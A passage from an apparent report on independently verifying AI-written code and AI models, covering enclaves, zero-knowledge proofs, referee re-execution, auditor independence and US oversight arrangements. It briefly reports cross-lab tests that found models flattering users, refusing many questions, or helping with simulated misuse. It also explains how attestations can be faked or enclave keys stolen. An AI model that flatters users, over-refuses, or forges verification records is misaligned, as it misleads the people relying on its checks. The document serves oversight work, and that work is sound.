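| The maker and version of each tool and simulator | A supplied a tool, or used the same one to write the patch |
| Who wrote the specification and the expected results | Nobody outside A decided what counts as correct |
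| What the reviewer saw besides the patch | The reviewer had read A's explanation of it |

A must disclose similar details about its authoring pipeline, because the name of B's model is of little use to C unless C also knows which model wrote the patch.

SLSA's format can record some of this. A later version of SLSA's *Verification summary* includes the versions of the verifier's components, where B could record its model. The optional list of input attestations could refer to a signed record of the test data. B can also add its own fields, but the format requires software to ignore fields it doesn't recognise. If B writes "test data supplied by A" in a new field, C's software will accept the attestation as before until C updates it to read that field.

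Missing information also needs a clear meaning. In SLSA's summary, an empty list of dependencies means the artefact has none, while a missing list means the verifier makes no claim about them. C should read B's disclosures the same way. If B does not mention shared tools, C should not take that as evidence that there are none.

SLSA deliberately lets software producers keep suppliers and build details confidential, and the format exists largely so that others can accept a summary without the underlying evidence. That is reasonable when C only wants to delegate a routine check, but it can hide a dependency that makes the check worthless. B may also be unaware of a dependency, for example if its model's developer doesn't reveal what the model was trained on. Disclosure can therefore reveal dependencies to C but can't rule out others.

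### Withdrawing a verdict

If B later discovers the problem with A's data, B's old attestation will still have a valid signature and a PASSED result. SLSA's summary has no field for an expiry date or for an address where C could check whether B has withdrawn the attestation. B and C have to arrange expiry and withdrawal themselves.

B could publish a list of withdrawn verdicts. A companion to the Verifiable Credentials standard does this with a string of bits, one for each credential. Each credential includes its position in the string, and the issuer withdraws the credential by changing that bit to 1. C downloads the whole string, which has at least 131,072 positions, so B doesn't learn which verdict C is checking. ERC-8004 would let a validator answer the same request again, and the registry would then show the new score as current. In a public log, B can't erase the original verdict but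 can add a withdrawal.

All these methods depend on C checking the verdict again. Web browsers have often accepted a certificate when they could not reach the service that lists revoked ones, so an attacker who controlled the connection could block the check. Shorter certificate lifetimes have partly solved this problem. New public website certificates have been limited to 200 days since March 2026, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029. B could similarly issue verdicts that last a week and renew them only while it still stands by them. If an attacker then blocked notice of a withdrawal, C would rely on the withdrawn verdict for at most a week.

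How much B must withdraw depends on what went wrong. If one engineer misread one result, B can withdraw a single verdict. If someone stole B's key, C should reject everything signed after the theft. A thief can backdate signatures, so C needs timestamps from a party other than B. If the test data were faulty, B must withdraw every verdict that relied on them. Suppose B issued 4,000 verdicts this year and used A's faulty data for 300. If each attestation includes the hash of its test data, B can identify those 300. Otherwise it may have to withdraw all 4,000, much as browser makers had to reject every certificate from DigiNotar.

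The patch stays installed after B withdraws its attestation, so C should record which attestation justified each installation in order to find the affected systems quickly. B should also give its reason for withdrawing, because C's response depends on it. If the patch blocks genuine refunds, C should remove it or find a workaround at once. If B's test data were unsuitable, C might keep the patch while B repeats the tests, and compare its refund requests with the bank's record of payments in the meantime.

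## Can an outsider verify work it is not allowed to see?

Laboratory B can send refund requests to A's compiled library, as any customer could. But B has to analyse the source code to find every condition under which the library refuses a refund, including conditions that B's requests never trigger. A may regard that code as its most valuable property. If B relies on A's description of the code instead, B's report only repeats what A said.

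Developers of AI models have even more to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, which gives their owners a strong reason not to reveal the *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Verifiers need secrecy too, because B's held-out tests lose much of their value once A has read them.

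Four arrangements let B or C learn something about work that A won't publish.

| Arrangement | Who outside A sees the source | What C learns | What C must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised access | B's engineers | B examined what A showed it | B's honesty and A's candour |
| Protected processor | Nobody | A stated program gave this result on this source | The chip's maker and whoever holds the machine |
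| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody | A stated program gave this result on this source | The cryptography and the proof software |
| Re-execution with a referee | Whoever repeats the work | Which of two conflicting results is false | At least one honest party |

### Supervised access under contract

B's engineers could read the source on A's premises, or on a laptop that A issues and monitors, under an agreement that makes B liable for leaks. Companies do something similar before a merger, when a "clean team" studies confidential figures but stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, recommends such arrangements and says the company should not be able to watch or influence the auditor's tests.

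METR (2026), which tests unreleased models for their developers, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's output. These rules protect the developer, but they can also keep information from relying parties. METR tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers, so a concern that falls outside the agreed report may never reach the public.

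C must also trust A to show B everything relevant. A could hold back an awkward bug report, and a hash wouldn't reveal this because it only confirms that B read the right version of the source. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests sampling logs at random, comparing public documents with private ones and protecting whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion.

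The same proposal very loosely estimates that a basic audit of an AI developer would cost $300,000–600,000, and continuous access several million dollars a year. In the basic audit, the auditor still takes the company's statements largely at face value. Reading one refund patch would cost far less, but A would still have to find staff to supervise B's engineers.

### Running the check inside a protected processor

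A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. In *remote attestation*, the processor hashes the software it loads into the enclave and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the hardware. Unlike an ordinary signed attestation, this doesn't depend on B's word about which program ran.

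Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to test a model that the auditor can't see with questions that the developer can't see. For A and B, their protocol would work like this:

1. The enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect, and creates a pair of keys. The processor signs the software's hash together with the public key.
2. A and B check the signature and the hash, so both know which software holds the private key.
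3. A encrypts its source for the enclave, and B encrypts its analysis program and rules.
4. The enclave decrypts both, hashes them and runs B's program on A's source in a sandbox.
5. The enclave releases a single overall result, with a signed statement that ties it to those hashes. The statement goes into a public log.

C also needs to link the secret source to the file it installs. The enclave could compile the source and add the hash of the compiled library to the statement.

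Limiting the output to a single result protects A, because the program could leak the source in a longer report. However, A's engineers can't tell from a bare "fail" what to fix.

Schnabl and colleagues measured the cost of running a small Llama model in an Amazon enclave that had no graphics processor (GPU). Processing 100,000 tokens, or pieces of text, cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a GPU multiplied it by about 22. They expect a total overhead of perhaps five times with enclaves that include GPUs. B's source analysis doesn't need a GPU, so it would probably avoid most of the extra cost.

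Google DeepMind has since tried GPU enclaves on one of its smaller commercial Gemini models, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested the model with unpublished prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. OpenMined, which makes the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. An earlier trial with staff from Anthropic and AISI used an open-source model as a stand-in, according to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. NIST is working with OpenMined to inform future voluntary standards.

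The enclaves in the Gemini test ran on Google's own cloud, so Google physically controlled the machines that were supposed to hide the prompts from it.

### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

Physical control matters because in 2025 researchers demonstrated three attacks that defeat protected processors by physically tampering with the connection between the processor and its memory. Two, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reported that the third, TEE.fail, worked on the newer type and so on the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD. TEE.fail also broke the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on those enclaves.

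The TEE.fail attack can extract private signing keys, according to The Hacker News (2025). An attacker who obtained the keys behind an attestation could sign a statement about a check that never ran.

Intel (2025) replied that physical attacks of this type were already outside the scope of its protection. AMD took the same position and said it had no plans to provide mitigations. The researchers recommended software countermeasures, which are likely to be expensive. When they published the attack, there was no evidence that anyone had used it in practice.

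C therefore needs to know who holds the machine. If A runs the enclave in its own server room, A has both the motive and the opportunity to cheat. A cloud company with no stake in the patch would be a better host. Schnabl and colleagues wrote before TEE.fail and relied on memory encryption to keep physical attackers out. They also suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, which would let C choose which attestation to believe. But every enclave would hold A's source and B's rules, so a breach of any one would expose both.

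### Proving a computation without revealing it

A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need to trust a chip maker. First, A publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that fixes the source without revealing it. A then runs B's analysis program and produces a proof that the program gives the stated result on the committed source. C can check this proof without seeing the source. Unlike a proof checked in Lean, which establishes that a mathematical statement is true, this proof confirms only what a particular computation produced.

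A has to see B's program, because whoever makes the proof must run the whole computation. B should hand over the program only after A has published the commitment, and should assume that A will know the program's rules from then on.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work for neural networks. The prover rewrites the computation as equations, usually in whole numbers modulo a large prime. Many of these equations involve long sums, and a method called *sumcheck* lets a verifier confirm a sum without adding up the terms.

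As a small example, suppose the secret terms are 3, 1, 4 and 2, which add up to 10, but a dishonest prover claims 11. The formula f(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y gives the four terms when x and y are each 0 or 1. The verifier asks for the sum over y, as a function of x. The honest answer is

g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 4 + 2x

and g(0) + g(1) = 10. To defend 11, the prover has to send a different line, such as 4 + 3x. The verifier now picks a random x, say 5. The false line gives 19 and the true one gives 14, so the prover has to defend another false claim, about a sum with half as many terms. The two lines agree only at x = 0. With a 31-bit prime, the chance of picking that value is less than one in a billion. After the last round, the verifier checks one value of f against the commitment. A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds.

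Checking a proof usually takes milliseconds to seconds, but making one is slow because AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic rather than the large whole numbers used in proofs, and because the proof has to cover every intermediate value as well as the result. Xia and colleagues collected most of the figures below, and those in the fourth row come from *zkLLMPoT* (2026). The rows are only roughly comparable because the hardware and security levels differ.

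| System | What it proves | Model size (parameters) | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds, about 1,000 times the step itself |
| DeepProve | Generated text | 124 million and 270 million | 174 and 86 tokens a minute |
| zkLLMPoT | Main operations in one pass over 512 tokens | 0.125–13 billion | 15.7–130.6 seconds |
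| Attestable | Generated text | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second |

Proving long answers has become more practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove 2,000 tokens with zkLLM, which assumes that each token needs a separate proof. Newer systems prove the whole text at once. At DeepProve's rate, proving 2,000 tokens would take under 12 minutes, though for a model about a hundred times smaller.

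Attestable's figure would be a far bigger advance. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* noted in August 2026 that the company had not disclosed its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the benchmark. Until specialists can examine the method, C would have to trust Attestable, which defeats much of the purpose of a proof.

A verifier can also accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own scheme commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds but reveals only those along one path through the network. A single check can therefore miss cheating on other paths, and the proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes.

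### Two parties and a referee

The fourth arrangement is to have two parties do the same computation and to investigate only if their results differ. Suppose A and B each run the refund library on the same 1,024 requests and hash the ledger after every request. Request 700 is a genuine second refund that the flawed library refuses. A hides the failure by recording the refund as paid, so the two final hashes differ.

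C acts as referee and asks both parties for their hash at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the dispute is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. C then halves the remaining range again.

| Round | Hashes compared after step | Result | Disputed step lies in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Same | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | Different | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Same | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | Different | 641–704 |
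| 5 | 672 | Same | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Same | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Same | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | Different | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Same | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Same | 700 |

After ten rounds, C takes the ledger as it stood after step 699, which both parties accept, and runs the library on request 700 alone. The library refuses the refund, so A's record is false. C could easily have repeated all 1,024 steps, but the method saves more work on longer computations, since one of about a billion steps would need only thirty rounds.

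*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to training and running neural networks. Hashing the full state of a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 15 seconds, so Verde doesn't hash every step. The parties save perhaps 20 checkpoints and send the referee all the hashes at once. They then rerun only the disputed stretch, with 20 more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat this until they reach a single training step. The reruns add less than 6% to the original work. Finally, the parties compare the individual operations within that step, and the referee recomputes at most one of them.

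The referee reaches the right result if at least one party is honest. If both parties collude, or suffer the same fault in a shared data centre, their results match and no dispute arises.

This arrangement also hides less than an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof. B needs everything required to repeat the work, and Verde's referee has the model's structure, starting weights and training data. The arrangement is most useful when A is willing to give one outside laboratory access and C can't repeat the computation itself.

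### Why two honest runs can disagree

The referee's method assumes that honest parties get identical results, down to the last bit. Neural networks often break this assumption because computers round after each addition. If a computer keeps three significant digits, then

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors, and different chips split it differently. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the resulting differences in execution order can change the scores a language model uses to choose its next token. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the texts diverge from there. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that reasoning models run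 on 12 hardware and software set-ups diverged on practically every problem within about the first 100 tokens.

A referee could accept small differences, but a dishonest party might then hide a small change among them. Arun and colleagues instead wrote a library, RepOps, that makes every chip add numbers in the same order. On an Nvidia A100, running a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 58% longer with RepOps, and training it took 67% longer. Running a model with 8 billion parameters took 98% longer. Since two parties do the work, running the larger model takes about four times the total computing time of one ordinary run. The real slowdown is probably greater, because RepOps requires 32-bit numbers and many models normally use faster 16-bit ones. RepOps also supports only one GPU per party, while large models need many.

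The refund ledger avoids the problem if the library counts money in whole cents, since computers add whole numbers exactly.

### A genuine run of a weak check

Enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs and referees have the same limit as the blockchain validators that rerun an agent's computation. They show that a stated check ran on a stated input, but not that the check was good or the patch is right. If B's secret rules cover memory errors but not wrongly refused refunds, the flawed patch passes.

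Secrecy makes a weak check harder to notice. If B's rules were public, a shop that had seen genuine refunds refused could read the rules and find the gap. When the rules are secret, C has only a hash, which identifies the rules but doesn't describe them.

In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the auditor and a regulator agree on the audit program and its data before the run. C and other shops could similarly appoint someone to read B's rules in confidence and confirm that they cover two genuine refunds of the same amount. B could also publish rules it no longer uses, so that shops could judge how thorough its checks have been.

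## Does it matter who chooses and pays the verifier?

If company A chooses laboratory B and pays its bill, B knows it may lose A's next contract by giving the refund patch a failing verdict. Under IEEE 1012, B would lack financial independence, but the standard doesn't estimate how much harm that does. The best evidence on this comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

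Since 1996, the more polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hires and pays its own auditor. The system had sensible safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees, the regulator recertified each team every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed a false report could lose its certification.

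Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing the work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. The changes ran through 2009 and 2010:

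- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund, not the plant, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants, which allowed a direct comparison.

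| | Plant hires the auditor | Researchers assign the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Smoke particles just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Smoke particles just under the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

The first two rows cover all the pollutants and are approximate because they combine several of the researchers' estimates. "Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a false reading is least likely to attract attention. Auditors hired by the plants overstated compliance by about 29 percentage points, while auditors assigned by the researchers overstated it by about 5 points, roughly 80% less.

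Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 in the second, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants it had been assigned than at plants that had hired it. The difference between the systems was therefore not simply due to the researchers finding more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and it came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom used its harshest penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in over 70% of cases where a plant was more than ten times over.

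In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) also tested more frequent inspections by the regulator. Inspections rose from 1.4 to 3.1 a year and official citations more than doubled. However, costly penalties did not increase significantly, and a preliminary analysis found no clear effect on pollution. The inspectors didn't depend on the plants for their income, but their findings had little effect, probably because they rarely cost a plant anything.

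The reformed audits cost about $1,300 more per plant, including the cost of cutting pollution, and brought benefits of perhaps $7,300. Duflo and colleagues call both figures tentative.

They also can't separate the effects of the changes, because they introduced them as a package. The bonus probably had its own effect, since reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began. The other parts seem to depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and carry on as before, and a reputation for leniency would still attract customers if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

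### What carries over to AI-generated work

The conflict of interest is the same for B as for an auditor in Gujarat, and a simple calculation shows how repeat checks could reduce it. Suppose B gains g by passing a patch it knows to be flawed, or hasn't tested. Another laboratory repeats a share r of B's checks, and exposes a false pass with probability d. If B then loses L in fines and future business, a false pass doesn't pay as long as

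r × d × L > g

With a gain of €1,000 and repeat checks on 20% of patches, the loss has to exceed €5,000 if the second laboratory always finds the flaw. If it finds the flaw only one time in ten, the loss has to exceed €50,000. The second laboratory will rarely find the flaw if it relies on the same model that A's agent used to write the patch, so B's incentive to be honest depends partly on whether the second laboratory's errors are independent of the agent's.

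Repeat checks are easier for software in one respect, because the second laboratory can test exactly the patch that B tested. Pollution varies from day to day, so two honest readings can differ.

The bonus works less well here. In Gujarat, a college measured the pollution again, so agreeing with its reading was a reasonable sign of accuracy. If the second laboratory's verdict comes from a language model, B can earn the bonus by using the same model, and both may then miss the second refund of €20. It would be better to base B's bonus on patches with known flaws, or on faults that shops report later.

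The Gujarat reform dealt with auditors who could easily find the truth but had good reasons not to report it. Paying B from a central fund removes a reason to lie and may lead B to look harder, but it doesn't change what B's reviewer considers a duplicate.

Plants also cleaned up because they feared the regulator. A has a similar reason to improve its patches only if shops refuse the ones that fail. An auditor in Gujarat visited three times a year, but A's agent may write several patches a day, so any system for assigning verifiers would have to be automatic.

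Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. They suggest that large auditors with reputations to protect might behave better than the small firms in their study, and that assignments longer than a year might suit work where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. An AI laboratory that must understand a large body of code probably needs that time too.

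### BF Borgers copied its old audits

Rich countries with specialised regulators have had similar failures. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) charged the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner with fraud affecting more than 1,500 company filings. The firm had told clients that its work would meet the required audit standards, and fabricated documents to make it appear that it did.

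According to Accounting Today's *SEC shuts down auditor BF Borgers*, the SEC found that the firm's staff had copied work papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and presented them as new. The firm also skipped the quality review required before issuing an audit report. The filings of 369 clients relied on its work between January 2021 and June 2023, and at least 75% of those filings fell short of the standards. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million, Time reported, and had to stop auditing companies that file with the SEC.

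Auditors of US public companies have had a dedicated oversight body since 2002, but their clients still pay them. The BF Borgers case shows that a very large failure can last two and a half years despite this oversight, though we can't tell from one case how common such failures are.

B could do the same thing with the refund patch by putting the new date and hash on last month's test report and signing it. The signature would be valid and the hash would match. A protected processor would make this much harder, because B would have no signed record for a test it never ran. Repeat checks would also help, but only if the patch had a flaw for the second laboratory to find.

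### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of something similar. Delve helps companies obtain security reports, such as SOC 2, which describe how well a company protects its customers' data. These reports are supposed to contain an outside auditor's own conclusions.

DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the company Delve produced fake evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions, and that the audit firms then approved the reports without a real examination. If so, the conclusions were written before any audit took place. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, which treats the allegations as fact, reports that 493 of the 494 reports in a leaked set were nearly identical.

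Delve disputes the claims. It attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc., and its chief executive has called the source a hacker, not a whistleblower. Templates could plausibly explain identical descriptions of an audit method, but they would be a poor explanation for identical results at companies with different systems. Only someone with the underlying evidence can tell which parts of the reports matched and why.

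Several customers have said they are moving to competitors. The start-up investor Y Combinator has cut ties with Delve, and WeMoral reports a class action. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that another investor, Insight Partners, appeared to delete posts about its investment, though it later restored the main one. None of this proves the allegations, because customers and investors may leave to protect their own reputations, and a lawsuit is only an allegation until a court rules on it.

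The allegations describe a conflict of interest that shop C could easily overlook. A might buy software that prepares evidence for an audit, and the software's seller might then find the auditor, B. B would depend on the seller for business, and the seller's customers want a fast pass. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be the ones to face the legal consequences. C should therefore find out who introduced B to A, as well as who paid B.

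### Five ways to assign a verifier

The main alternatives each give B a different temptation.

| Who assigns B | B's main temptation | Other weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A, the author | Pass the patch to keep A's business | A can limit what B examines |
| C, the relying party | Report trivial faults to justify the fee | A may refuse access, and other shops benefit without paying |
| A pool that assigns laboratories at random | Do the least work that the fixed fee allows | The draw may pick a laboratory without the right skills |
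| A government | Follow the government's priorities | Methods may be secret, and reviews slow |
| A competitor of A | Exaggerate faults, or trade leniency for leniency | A must show its work to a rival |

The author still usually hires the verifier because it is convenient. A knows when a patch is ready and can give B access to the code. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party directly hires the auditor.

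Credit ratings offer some evidence that verifiers are less biased when the relying party pays them. Duflo and colleagues cite a non-experimental comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

The difficulty is getting relying parties to pay. Suppose a thorough check of A's library costs €20,000 and 500 shops use it. That is only €40 each, but a shop that pays nothing can read the same verdict if B publishes it. If every shop waits for the others to pay, B never does the check. The shops could solve this by requiring A to add €40 to each licence and send the money to a fund that A doesn't control.

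Such a fund could assign laboratories at random, as in Gujarat. A could no longer choose a lenient one, and B would gain nothing by being lenient. However, random assignment doesn't make a laboratory's errors independent of those of A's agent. If 15 of the 20 laboratories in the pool use the model that wrote the patch, A will get one of them three times in four. The fund should first exclude laboratories whose errors coincide too often with those of A's agent, then draw from the rest.

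Whoever runs the pool also has to decide what the fee covers. A fixed fee gives a laboratory an incentive to do less work, so the pool needs repeat checks. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these add about $180 per plant per year, far less than the audits themselves cost.

### Governments as verifiers

A government can test work without depending on the author for money. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for their developers. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to AI Law Wiki's *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026* (2026). CAISI's evaluations test models rather than the work they produce, but they are an example of a government acting as a verifier.

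In June, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier version allowed up to 90 days, and that the White House postponed signing it over concerns about slowing innovation. Companies can decline, because the order rules out a mandatory licence.

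CAISI has its own budget but depends on the developers for access. It also answers to politicians. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI plan. A government that wants its country's companies to lead in AI may have its own reasons to avoid awkward findings about them.

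Secrecy makes such pressure hard to detect. On 4 August the White House discussed a model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. There may be good security reasons for keeping some tests secret, but the developers then know more about the criteria than the relying parties, and a company using one of these models can't judge what a good result means.

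### When competitors test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried the last arrangement in the table. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

OpenAI and Anthropic noticed different things when they tested each other's models. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for invented facts, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but made more errors. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude or o3 to help with simulated misuse, and that every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

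Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models overall, or better, and OpenAI reported several tests on which Claude did well. This gives some reassurance that neither company exaggerated its rival's faults. They may still have understated them, because two companies publishing reports on each other at the same time both have a reason to be polite. OpenAI also cautioned against exact comparisons, since each company knew its own models much better and had different access to the other's.

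A competitor has advantages as a verifier. It has the necessary skills, doesn't need the author's money, and has probably made different design choices. A rival maker of payment software might have argued for months about what counts as a duplicate refund, so it would think to test for one. It could run that test with only the compiled library. To check the source code, the two companies could use a protected processor on a neutral company's machine.

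Exchanges like this are harder to arrange when only one side stands to gain. OpenAI and Anthropic were of similar standing and each received a report in return, but a small company has much less to offer a large one.

### The White House accord

Outside verification of AI developers is currently mostly voluntary in the US. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control: a company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside party also assesses the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board oversees everything.

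For the third layer, each company commits to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator to carry out independent assessments" of its controls, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The text doesn't define "independent", and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't provide for an auditor appointed by the government. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and gives no detailed standards for what an auditor must test.

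The accord set no dates, but the six companies agreed some at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
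| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee | 31 January 2027 |

The auditor has no deadline for finishing its work. It may also start before there is much to audit, since the companies have agreed to hire it at least a month before their minimum standards are due. An auditor hired that early could help write those standards, and would then be assessing its own work.

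The White House's wording adds to this risk. Its statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), describes the companies as hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". Under the accord, monitoring is the company's job, and the auditor assesses how well the company does it. If the auditor helps with the monitoring, nobody outside the company is left to assess it. The statement may just be loosely worded, but the companies' contracts should specify which job the auditor has.

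Relying parties care about a verifier's ideological ties as well as its financial ones. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that administration officials had distrusted many of the groups best suited to auditing AI because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many supporters favour slowing AI development. The concern is legitimate because a verifier's beliefs can bias its verdict, and it also applies to an auditor who believes that AI development must not slow down. Published methods and repeat checks by a group with different views protect against this bias better than excluding one side.

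### Does the accord need a definition of independence?

Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, a firm that audits technology companies. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that without agreed standards for auditors, two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One developer might hire a firm that had helped design its controls. Another might agree a scope so narrow that it excluded the main risks, and customers might still read the result as approval of the whole system.

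She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the assessors' work. She also wants reports to explain what the assessor left out. She suggests accreditation, a formal check of an assessor's competence and impartiality, where appropriate.

Schellman sells accredited AI audits, as the article discloses, so it would probably gain from such rules. Desai's description of the gap is correct, and The National Law Review's analysis supports much of it. Her commercial interest matters more when judging the remedies, because strict qualifications can keep out small research groups that are good at finding faults in models but have never done a formal audit. Desai does argue that technical evaluators and professional auditors are both useful.

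Her proposals would all allow the developer to choose and pay the auditor. The Gujarat experiment gives reason to doubt that they would be enough. Auditors there had to meet minimum qualifications and could lose their certification, but they still reported false readings until someone other than the plants they audited assigned them, paid them and repeated their measurements. Independent review of assessors' work comes closest to those repeat measurements, provided that the reviewers redo some of the tests and don't just read the paperwork, which an auditor can fabricate, as BF Borgers did.

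The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, is concerned about what assessors examine as well as who they are. Its 2026 paper, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An assessment therefore has to cover the harms that matter to the people affected, which a developer who sets the scope may have little reason to include.

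The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but adds that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Changing who pays the verifier cannot solve that problem.

### Proposals in Congress

The accord suggests that turning its steps into law may make sense. Existing proposals would do this in different ways. Some would create a market of private verification organisations, while others would set up a single testing body, have a government agency approve systems before release, or place outside assessors within AI companies.

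The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026, is the broadest recent text. It has a section on CAISI and another that groups independent verification with transparency and whistleblower protection. That grouping makes sense because an employee may be the only person who knows that a company has hidden something from its auditor.

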